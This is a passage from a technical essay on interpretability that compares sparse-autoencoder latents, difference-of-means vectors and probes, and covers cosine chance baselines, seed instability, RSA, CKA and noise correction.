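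The encoder weights are a filter, which measures a concept, as a probe's weights do. The decoder direction is a pattern, which describes what the concept adds to the activation, as a difference of means does. Suppose "dog" adds multiples of $(1, 0)$ to a two-coordinate activation and "grass" adds multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$. These are the two decoder directions. To measure "dog" without interference from "grass", the encoder needs weights whose dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ is zero, such as $(1, -0.75)$. The cosine between these weights and the "dog" decoder direction is 0.8, although both vectors are for the same concept. A low cosine between a decoder direction and a probe's weights may therefore reflect only the difference between a pattern and a filter.

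The decoder equation also gives an exact link to the difference of means. If we average it over the positive examples, do the same for the negative ones, and subtract, we get

$$d = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Delta_j v_j + r ,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the average activation of latent $j$ on positive examples minus its average on negative ones, and $r$ is the corresponding difference in reconstruction error. The difference of means is thus a weighted sum of decoder directions. A single latent can match $d$ closely only if it accounts for most of the sum.

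Suppose ten latents contribute equally to the difference of means $d$, and their directions are at right angles. One is a perfect "dog" latent, and the others respond to things that often appear with dogs, such as leashes, grass and daylight. The cosine between the "dog" latent and $d$ is then $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. It is low because the SAE has separated the concept from the things that usually appear with it, while the difference of means has not. A low cosine therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the SAE.

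### Choosing a latent

The simplest rule is to take the latent with the largest $|\Delta_j|$. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, also ranked latents this way, but kept between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 131,072 for concepts such as sycophancy and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They rebuilt the activations from those latents, then used the rebuilt activations to compute a difference of means or train a probe.

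The rule favours latents with large activations. It ranks a latent whose average rises from 10 to 12 above one whose average rises from 0 to 1, even if the second separates the classes perfectly. If $\Delta_j$ is negative, the latent is more active when the concept is absent, so its decoder direction needs a minus sign.

Another rule treats each latent as a classifier and takes the best one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) applies a threshold to each latent's activation and compares latents by F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most of the positive examples and on few others. This rule ignores the scale of the activations, but with so many latents to choose from, some will do well by luck. If 16,384 latents had nothing to do with "dog" and each was active on a random half of 100 photos, 50 with dogs and 50 without, the best would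 still classify about 70 photos correctly. Researchers therefore need to score the chosen latent on new examples.

Even a fairly measured classification score is weak evidence about a latent's decoder direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which the decoder directions or the encoder weights stayed at or near their random starting values. On a standard benchmark that tests how well a few latents classify a concept, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A latent may therefore detect dogs reasonably well even though its decoder direction has barely moved from its random starting value.

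If no single latent suffices, one can train a small probe on the activations of, say, five latents with large $|\Delta_j|$. The probe is a classifier, so getting a vector from it requires choosing how to weight the five decoder directions. Weighting them by the probe's weights mixes a filter (the weights) with patterns (the decoder directions). Weighting them by $\Delta_j$ avoids this and gives a partial sum of the equation for $d$. This sum approaches $d - r$ as the number of latents grows, so with enough latents, an SAE that reconstructs well must agree with the difference of means, whatever the concept. A cosine from a many-latent vector therefore means little unless we know how many latents went into it.

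### Why matching by cosine is circular

The remaining rule takes the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with a supervised vector, such as $d$:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; \frac{v_j \cdot d}{\|v_j\|\,\|d\|} .$$

Finding the decoder direction nearest to a known direction is a legitimate way to test whether an SAE's dictionary contains it. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the TopK version recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

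It is circular to use the rule to pick the "dog" latent and then report its cosine with $d$ as evidence that an SAE and a difference of means agree, because the rule picks the latent with the largest of the $M$ cosines. That cosine would be positive even if the SAE had missed the concept entirely, and the experiments on artificial data suggest that SAEs miss many rare concepts.

Comparing the chosen latent with a probe's weights instead does not remove the problem, because the probe and $d$ come from the same examples and often point in similar directions. Splitting the data doesn't remove it either, because if $d$ is reliable, both halves give nearly the same vector and select the same latent. Searching over thousands of directions inflates the cosine, and more data doesn't reduce the number of directions searched.

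A better procedure selects the latent by its activations, then computes the cosine. The selection still isn't fully independent of the cosine. For a latent that is active on every example, the offset cancels and $\Delta_j = u_j \cdot d$, so choosing the largest activation difference means choosing the encoder weights with the largest dot product with $d$. The dependence is weaker in practice because most latents are inactive most of the time and the cosine uses $v_j$ instead of $u_j$. I would trust a match more if the latent also classified new examples well.

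### How high a cosine does chance produce?

Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions are nearly at right angles when $n$ is large. Their cosine is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, as *Axis Tour* (2024) derives for word embeddings. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density of the cosine $z$, which is proportional to $(1 - z^2)^{(n-3)/2}$.

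Matching by cosine takes the best of $M$ such directions. The probability that one of them exceeds a cosine of $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so the expected number that do is about $M e^{-nt^2/2}$. This equals 1 when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}} ,$$

which is about where we should expect the best of the $M$ cosines to fall. For 16,384 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives 0.09. It slightly overstates the typical maximum, but it is close enough to serve as a benchmark.

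The chance level for the best cosine depends mainly on the number of dimensions. The dictionary size $M$ has little effect because it enters only through the square root of a logarithm. The chance level is 0.16 for the DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which has 32,000 latents in 768 dimensions, and 0.08 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B. A best cosine of 0.12 would thus be above chance in the language model and below it in the vision encoder.

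These figures assume that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, and real activations are not. *Axis Tour* states the relevant condition, that no single coordinate may dominate the dot product. Activations in trained networks usually vary much more along some directions than along others, and an SAE trained to reconstruct them has good reason to place its decoder directions where the variance is. If we draw both vectors from a distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of their cosine is about $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, where

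$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} \Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This effective number of dimensions equals $n$ if the variance is the same in every direction and is smaller otherwise. With $n_{\text{eff}} = 100$, the best of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.4.

A direction shared by all activations raises the baseline cosine further. If every decoder direction and every concept vector has a component of 0.45 along it, their cosines average $0.45^2 \approx 0.2$ before any search for the closest match. Taking a difference of means removes the shared direction only if both classes contain the same amount of it. If activations on dog photos are longer than the rest, for example, some of it remains.

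A stricter test could adapt a method from Korznikov and colleagues, who drew the initial decoder directions for some SAEs from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. Searching a random dictionary drawn this way would show how high a cosine the covariance of the activations produces by itself. Another option is to keep the trained dictionary, shuffle the labels of the examples many times, and each time recompute $d$ and repeat the search. A difference of means from shuffled labels is noise with the covariance of the activations, so it tends to point towards the same high-variance directions as the decoder.

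Either test needs to be repeated at every layer. If activations concentrate in fewer directions in deeper layers, the chance level and the best-match cosine would both rise with depth, even if the SAE represented the concept equally well at every layer.

### When one concept has several latents, or none of its own

All these rules assume that a single latent matches the concept. In a small dictionary, one latent may cover all dogs, but in a larger one, separate latents may cover terriers, hounds and puppies, which is called feature splitting. If these latents share a decoder direction, any of them still gives the concept vector, but each is active on only some dogs and so makes a poor classifier for "dog". If their directions differ, choosing one gives a vector for a narrower concept, such as terriers.

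Absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent may stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The training objective encourages a sparse autoencoder to merge features that occur together. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" each contribute one unit to an activation, along orthogonal directions. Under an L1 penalty with weight $\beta$, two separate latents have a total penalty of $2\beta$, while a single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with $z = \sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of $1.41\beta$. In a TopK SAE, merging frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. But the merged latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only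 0.71 with the direction specific to lions. By the same mechanism, a latent for "dog" may have absorbed part of "animal", while the latent for "animal" stays inactive on dogs.

Peng and colleagues think the standard picture of splitting is too pessimistic. In their theory, activations are built from a fixed set of atomic features, and larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common, provided that the number of active latents is suitable. A broad feature that disappears when it splits should therefore return in a dictionary with room for both the feature and its parts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. They also tested hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Features at every level were recovered best at one of the two largest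 sizes, and some broad features disappeared and then returned.

This is encouraging for common concepts, though 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs went unmatched in at least one larger SAE. The experiments also use final text embeddings, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds at each layer of a language model or a vision encoder.

### A different seed gives a different dictionary

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed used to generate its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30%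 for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations.

Features overlapped more across seeds in SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs, and less in larger dictionaries. Overlap was nearly constant over the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. An SAE's vector for a concept is therefore least reproducible in those layers, which alone could lower its cosine with a difference of means there.

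Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a counterpart in the other SAEs, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in almost every other run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because this test compares only decoder directions. The model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

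Stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones (on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%) and accounted for most of the reconstruction. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic explanations of 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable latents. A common concept with a meaning beyond its spelling, such as "dog", therefore seems to have a reasonable chance of getting a stable latent, while a rare concept seems to have a lower one.

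Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span similar subspaces, which suggests that each run divides the same subspace into different latents. A supervised vector could be compared with the whole subspace instead of one latent, but a close fit would provide almost no evidence about a single concept. The subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 coordinates, and even a random vector has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$ with its projection onto a subspace that large.

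One remedy is the archetypal SAE, which Fel and others proposed in 2025. It ties each decoder direction to archetypes taken from the data, as Gerasimov and colleagues note in their review of stability methods. In its strict form, every decoder direction must be a weighted average of real activations, which leaves much less room for the directions to vary with the random seed. However, these averages all contain whatever the activations have in common. Unless researchers first subtract the overall mean, this strengthens the case for a null that accounts for a shared direction.

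Other remedies involve training several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. A simpler option when comparing methods is to repeat the matching on SAEs trained with a few different seeds. If the chosen "dog" direction changes from seed to seed, its cosine with $d$ in any one SAE depends partly on the choice of seed.

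### When are two latents the same?

The seed studies mostly treat a high decoder cosine as proof of identity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show how much this leaves out. They compare three measures of similarity between latents $j$ and $k$ from different SAEs at the same place in a model. Decoder similarity is the cosine of $v_j$ and $v_k$. Activation similarity measures whether they are active on the same inputs:

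$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity provably do not constrain each other, even for SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, if one latent is active on dogs indoors, another is active on dogs outdoors, and both add the same vector, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Conversely, if dogs and leashes always appeared together in the data, a "dog" latent and a "leash" latent could be active on exactly the same inputs but have decoder directions at right angles.

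Splitting a latent gives intermediate activation similarities. In the idealised case, one latent splits into several that share its decoder direction and divide its inputs between them. A piece that accounts for a share $q$ of the original's squared activation has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{q}$ with the original. If the latent splits into four equal pieces, each has an activation similarity of 0.5 and a decoder similarity of 1 with the original.

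Causal similarity combines the other two. Suppose that removing a latent changes the output in proportion to its contribution, and that the same matrix $J$ converts changes in activation into changes in output for every input. Then

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho_{jk} \cos(J v_j, J v_k) .$$

Causal similarity therefore cannot exceed activation similarity in magnitude. Two latents that are never active together have zero causal similarity, even if their decoder directions match closely. The matrix can also change the angles between directions, so two directions that are orthogonal in activation space may have identical effects on the output. In a real network, the conversion varies with the input and is only approximately linear. The proof for that case gives a looser bound based on a weighted version of activation similarity.

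The theorem on decoder and activation similarity is the most important one for concept vectors. A decoder direction could have a cosine of 0.9 with the difference of means for "dog" even if its latent is active on only a few dogs, or on something else entirely. The cosine compares only directions, so testing whether a latent detects the concept requires looking at its activations.

The same paper measures how much latents overlap instead of calling them identical or different. Its method divides each latent's share of the total squared activation among the latents of the other SAE, favouring those with similar activations. In two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, one latent from each was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the method assigned 99% of the first latent's share to the second, but that amount made up only 55% of the second's share. The second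 latent apparently covers the first and a good deal more, which a single cosine cannot show.

### Following a latent through the layers

Researchers can compute a difference of means the same way at every layer, which makes it simple to test whether a concept's direction stabilizes with depth. With SAEs, they usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, so latent 512 at layer 7 has no built-in relation to latent 512 at layer 8, and they have to match latents between dictionaries. A failed match may mean that the concept changed, that it split, or that the two training runs happened to learn different dictionaries.

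Successful matches can mislead as well. An earlier study got good results matching latents across adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the good results probably depend on that.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoid having to match latents between layers by training one SAE on all of them. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, so each latent has the same decoder direction at every layer. Since activations at adjacent layers are similar, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on for that token. Over 10 million tokens, latents were active at many layers. For a standard multi-layer SAE, the variance in the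 layer at which a given latent was active was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together. But for a given latent and a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of that latent's total. A latent might be active at layer 4 for one token and at layer 9 for another, but seldom at both for the same token.

This fits poorly with the idea that a concept emerges at one depth and then keeps a fixed direction. It fits better with Henry's finding that differences of means change direction as separability rises and falls, since different fixed-direction latents would then have to represent the concept at different depths. The design cannot show this change directly because it forces each latent to keep one direction at all depths. The SAEs also reconstruct the activations imperfectly. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.35 to 1.48, depending on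 the model.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested whether cosine similarity between decoder vectors shows which latents influence which across a layer. They looked for triples in Pythia-160M consisting of one latent from the residual stream after layer 7, one from the output of layer 8's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and one from the residual stream after layer 8. Where the first two were active together, they removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the effect on the third latent. The third latent's activation changed by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88.0% of those strong cases, neither of the first two latents had a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. In 62.1%, neither reached 0.4.

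In a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, the miss rates were 53.6% at a cosine threshold of 0.7 and 18.9% at 0.4, but these are not directly comparable with the Pythia rates because Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in Gemma. A high cosine did predict a strong effect in Pythia. Among triples whose perceptron and affected latents had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

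These miss rates concern influence, which is a broader relation than identity. Latents for "leash" and "barking" might jointly activate a latent for "dog" at the next layer, but a cosine comparison should not match "leash" with "dog". The experiment therefore shows that low decoder cosines are not enough to conclude that latents at layer 7 have no influence on a latent at layer 8, but it does not show that cosines fail to match 88% of concepts between layers.

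## How does representational similarity analysis compare concept vectors?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two sets of concept vectors by the distances among the concepts within each set, so it works even when the sets come from models of different widths. Cosine similarity requires both vectors to be in the same space and compares only one concept at a time.

The method comes from neuroscience. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but it was hard to match a model's units to cells or to points in a brain scan. They avoided this problem by comparing tables of distances among items. Each table's rows and columns are the items, so two tables line up as long as both systems received the same items.

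### From vectors to a score

To compare two methods at one layer, we choose $N$ concepts and compute one vector per concept with each method. For each method, we then fill in a dissimilarity matrix with the distance between every pair of concepts:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(v_i, v_j) .$$

Each matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so the $N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal contain all the information. We list those entries in the same order for both methods, replace each distance with its rank in its own list, and correlate the ranks. The result is Spearman's rank correlation, which we use as the RSA score. We then use a permutation test to estimate how often unrelated matrices would score as high.

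*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes several distances that could go into the matrix. Euclidean distance is a poor choice for concept vectors because it depends on their lengths, which each method sets differently. A difference of means is long when the classes are far apart, the length of a probe's weight vector depends on the regularisation, and a sparse autoencoder's decoder direction usually has length 1 by construction. Correlation distance, another popular option, subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates, which changes if we rotate the axes. Cosine distance ignores length and stays the same when the axes are rotated.

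Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks because there is seldom reason to expect the distances in two systems to be linearly related. When one matrix contains many tied distances, they prefer Kendall's tau-a, another rank correlation. In their simulation, two simplified models with many ties scored higher on Spearman's correlation than the model that had generated the data. Concept vectors almost never produce exact ties, so Spearman's correlation is usually adequate for comparing them.

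### An example with four concepts

Suppose two methods give these distances for cat, dog, car and truck:

| Pair | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| cat–car | 0.9 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 0.8 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 |
| dog–car | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| dog–truck | 1.0 | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| car–truck | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Four of the six ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. With $m = 6$ distances and no ties, Spearman's correlation is

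$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{m(m^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{210} = 0.89 .$$

For the permutation test, we shuffle the concept names in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recompute the score. Four names have $4! = 24$ orders. The original order gives the highest score, so $p = 1/24$, or about 0.042. With four concepts, $p$ can't be smaller than this, however well the methods agree.

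Each concept contributes to three of the six distances, so an error in the "cat" vector changes all three. An ordinary table for Spearman's correlation assumes six independent values, so the $p = 0.017$ it gives for a correlation of 0.89 is not valid here.

The score of 0.89 depends mostly on both methods separating animals from vehicles. Of the 24 orders, the eight that keep the animals paired with each other, and so the vehicles too, score between 0.43 and 0.89, and none of the other 16 scores above 0.31. One of those eight swaps cat with car and dog with truck in one matrix, and it still scores 0.83. To test for finer agreement, we would have to shuffle names only within each group, which leaves four orders and a smallest possible $p$ of 0.25.

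Nili and colleagues say that the test needs at least seven items, because six can be ordered in only 720 ways, and their software requires 20. Twenty concepts give 190 distances and far too many orders to list, so researchers sample several thousand shuffles. The $p$-value is the fraction of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, with one added to both the numerator and the denominator.

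A small $p$ shows only that the two matrices are related, which is easy to achieve when both methods are trained on the same photographs. It doesn't test whether agreement is higher at layer 20 than at layer 5, because shuffling the names simulates unrelated matrices, while the null hypothesis for convergence is that the relation is equally strong at both layers. To test such a difference, Nili and colleagues suggest a bootstrap that resamples the concepts with replacement and recomputes both scores each time, though they warn that it is slightly optimistic.

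### What the score leaves out

Applying the same rotation $Q$ to every vector in a set changes no distances, because $(Qu) \cdot (Qv) = u \cdot v$. Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates, method A's vectors are all zero in the last 500, and method B's vectors contain the same numbers moved to the last 500, with zeros in the first 500. The two dissimilarity matrices are identical, so the RSA score is 1, but the cosine between the two methods' vectors is 0 for "dog" and every other concept.

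Two methods can also give similar vectors for every concept and still show low agreement under RSA. If every concept's two vectors have a cosine of 0.95, they are about 18 degrees apart, so the angle between two concepts can differ by up to about 36 degrees from one method to the other. When the concepts are all about equally far from one another, much smaller shifts can scramble the order of the distances. So RSA works best on a set in which some concepts are much more closely related than others.

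RSA also does not remove the difference between filters and patterns. In the earlier example, the patterns for "dog" and "grass", $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, have a cosine of 0.6. The filter for "dog" is $(1, -0.75)$ and the filter for "grass" is $(0, 1)$, so their cosine is −0.6. Two concepts can thus be close as patterns but far apart as filters. Comparing probe weights with decoder directions could therefore give a low or even negative RSA score even when both methods describe the same concepts perfectly. Converting the probe's weights into patterns before computing the distances avoids this problem.

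Direct cosines show whether two methods find the same direction at one layer of one model, which RSA cannot do. RSA is the better choice when there is no common space, as with two models of different widths. Both are worth reporting when tracking agreement across depth. Low cosines with a high RSA score would mean that the two methods arrange the concepts similarly but in different directions, perhaps because one set of vectors is roughly a rotated copy of the other. High cosines with a low RSA score would suggest that the chosen concepts have too little structure for RSA to detect.

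Both also help compare layers of a single residual stream. If all the concept vectors rotate together between layers 10 and 20, their cosines across layers fall while the RSA score stays high. Henry's finding that differences of means rotate as separability rises and falls is therefore compatible with a stable concept geometry.

### Concepts or inputs as items

Most RSA studies of neural networks use inputs as the items. With 1,000 photographs, say, each entry of the matrix is the distance between the activations for two photographs. This needs no labels or concept vectors. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), for example, uses RSA over prompts to find attention heads whose outputs group prompts by concept.

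At a given layer, a difference of means, a probe and an SAE all start from the same activations, so there is only one matrix of distances between inputs, and RSA over inputs can't measure whether the three methods agree. It can compare two layers or two models, but the score then depends on everything that makes photographs differ, including lighting, background and composition. Two encoders might get a high score because both group photographs by background, even if their "dog" and "wolf" vectors are related in quite different ways.

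The number of items also differs. A thousand photographs give 499,500 pairwise distances, but if they show only 20 kinds of object, the study still provides little evidence about how the network arranges concepts in general.

### CKA and SVCCA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA. Let $Y$ be a matrix with one column per item, and let $K = Y^\top Y$ be the table of dot products between items. Let $H$ be the matrix that subtracts the average over items. For two representations $a$ and $b$, the linear version of CKA is

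$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_a H K_b H)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_a H K_a H)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_b H K_b H)}} .$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between two tables of centred similarities, each treated as one long vector. It uses similarities where RSA uses distances, uses actual values where RSA usually uses ranks, and always includes centring. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that, under a simple model of how networks store features, linear CKA and a form of RSA (the Pearson correlation of two tables of dot products) tend to the same value as the number of inputs grows.

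RSA and CKA can give very different scores for a small set of concept vectors, because CKA includes the diagonal of each similarity table and RSA leaves it out. For example, suppose two methods each produce 17 concept vectors, all of them unrelated random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The directions within each set are nearly orthogonal, so both tables have ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. CKA is then about 0.99 even though the two sets have nothing in common, while the expected RSA score is 0. CKA is safer with thousands of inputs than with a few dozen concepts.

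Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is more permissive than either. It first reduces each representation to the directions along which the items vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of the remaining coordinates in each representation so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible over the items. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and the score is the average of the correlations. Because the weights can take any values, rotating a representation does not change the score, and stretching it can change the score only by altering which directions the first step keeps.

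| Measure | Needs a shared space | Changed by rotating one set | Changed by stretching one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine | yes | yes | yes |
| RSA (cosine distance) | no | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | no | no | yes |
| SVCCA | no | no | only slightly, if few directions are dropped |

An SVCCA score of 0.7 is therefore not stronger evidence of similarity than an RSA score of 0.2. Because SVCCA fits its weights to the data, its chance scores also rise when there are few items, so each score needs its own baseline.

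### How noise imitates convergence

We compute every concept vector from a limited number of examples, so every dissimilarity matrix contains noise, which lowers the RSA score. If the errors in the two matrices are independent, then approximately

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \sqrt{r_A \, r_B} ,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities of the two matrices. The same formula gave the expected cosine of 0.67 between two noisy estimates of one direction, in the discussion of probes for English text.

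Suppose two methods have a true agreement of 0.8 at every layer. In an early layer, both matrices have a reliability of 0.5, so the observed score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. In a late layer, both have a reliability of 0.9, so the observed score is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A plot of the observed scores would look like strong convergence between the methods, although their true agreement never changes.

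Where a concept's separability is low, the class means differ little compared with the scatter around them, so the same number of examples gives a noisier mean difference. If separability rises with depth, mean differences should tend to become more reliable too. Nili and colleagues advise against formally comparing matrices that contain different amounts of noise, and matrices from early and late layers will often differ in this way.

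To estimate the reliability, we can split the examples of each concept into two halves, compute all the vectors from each half, build a matrix from each set, and correlate the two matrices. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this half-data correlation $r$ into a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full data, so 0.33 becomes about 0.5. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate steadier. Dividing the observed score by $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$ then gives the corrected score. In the example, $0.40/0.5$ and $0.72/0.9$ both equal 0.8, so the apparent convergence disappears.

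The correction can easily go wrong when the errors are not independent. A difference of means and a probe trained on the same photographs are both affected by the peculiarities of those photographs, which raises the observed score. Dividing by the reliabilities then overcorrects, and the result may exceed 1. It is better to compute one method's vectors from the first half of the data and the other's from the second, and to correct with the reliabilities of vectors computed from half the data.

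Low reliabilities can make the corrected score misleading even when the errors are independent. If the observed score is 0.15 and both reliabilities are about 0.1, the corrected score is 1.5, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Small errors in the reliabilities also change the result greatly, and if a reliability is negative, as it was for one probe on Yoruba text, the correction cannot be applied. I would not interpret a corrected score at a layer where either reliability is below about 0.3, though any cutoff is arbitrary.

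For SAEs, estimating reliability by splitting the examples in half misses a large source of error. If both halves select the same latent for every concept, the two matrices are identical and the estimated reliability is 1. But an SAE trained with another random seed might learn different latents. The estimate therefore needs to include several training runs, which takes much more compute than splitting a dataset.

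Nili and colleagues use a related idea, the noise ceiling, the score a perfect model would be expected to reach given the noise in the data. They estimate its upper bound by comparing each subject's matrix with the average over all subjects, and its lower bound by comparing each matrix with the average over the other subjects. SAEs trained with different seeds could take the place of subjects. For two methods with the same true geometry, the ceiling is $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, or 0.5 and 0.9 in the example. A graph of the observed scores and this ceiling at each layer is easier to judge than corrected scores alone.

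Noise can also make the two similarity matrices agree. Two noisy estimates of the same vector differ, so noise makes related concepts look less similar than they are. If "cat" has 500 examples and "ferret" has 20, the ferret vector will be noisy under both methods and will look far from every other vector, even "cat". Both matrices then partly reflect the number of examples per concept, which raises the correlation between them. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, demonstrated a similar problem in brain imaging, where the usual way of estimating activity patterns from noisy scans added spurious structure to the similarity matrix.

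The simplest protection is to use the same number of examples for every concept. Another is to compute each distance from two independent halves of the data, as the product

$$(u_1 - v_1) \cdot (u_2 - v_2) ,$$

where the subscripts refer to the halves. The errors in the halves are independent, so they average out instead of adding to the distance. Nili and colleagues build their own measure, the linear-discriminant $t$ value, on this principle. If the true distance is zero, it is as likely to be negative as positive.

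### Centring

Concept vectors from one layer often share a component. If we compute "cat", "dog" and "car" as differences from the same set of random photographs, each vector includes the negative of that set's average, along with any sampling error in it. This shared component can make unrelated concepts look similar. For example, two orthogonal vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0, but adding the same component of length 2, orthogonal to both, to each vector raises their cosine to $4/5 = 0.8$.

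A shared component of constant size would mostly compress the distances without changing their order, but concepts usually contain different amounts of it. Two concepts have a cosine of 0.8 if their shared component has length 2, and 0.2 if it has length 0.5. The order of the distances then reflects how much of the shared component each concept has. Two methods that both pick up these amounts will get a high RSA score, even if they disagree about everything that distinguishes one concept from another.

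Centring subtracts the average concept vector from every vector in the set before the cosines are computed. This removes what the vectors have in common, but it also makes every distance depend on which concepts are in the set. The centred vectors add up to zero, so if all $N$ of them are about equally long, the average cosine between pairs is about $-1/(N-1)$. For cat, dog, car and truck, this is −0.33, and the animals and vehicles lie on opposite sides of the origin. If we add ten more animals, the average moves towards the animals and the distance between "cat" and "dog" grows, although neither original vector has changed.

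I would therefore use at least 20 varied concepts, treat both methods and all layers the same way, and report scores with and without centring. Agreement that disappears after centring comes from the shared component.

### Networks with the same features can score low

When we compare two networks instead of two methods, superposition adds another complication. Two networks can represent exactly the same features but pack them into their neurons differently. We might want a similarity score of 1, since the content is the same, but two recent papers show that common measures can give a much lower score.

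Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, study measures that match the neurons of one network with those of another. If each neuron in the first network responds to one feature and each neuron in the second responds equally to $n$ features, the best match has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks, differing only in random seed, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. When they compared how the neurons combined the shared features, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

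They then trained an SAE on each network and matched latents instead of neurons. The scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two smallest networks had few features in common. Neuron matching depends on the choice of axes, so rotation alone lowers its scores. These results therefore don't show that RSA has the same problem.

Liu and colleagues, who include all three authors of the earlier paper, extend the argument to RSA and CKA. They assume that a network turns a vector $z$ of $n$ feature values into $m$ neuron activations, $y = Az$, with $m < n$. The dot product of the activations for two inputs is then

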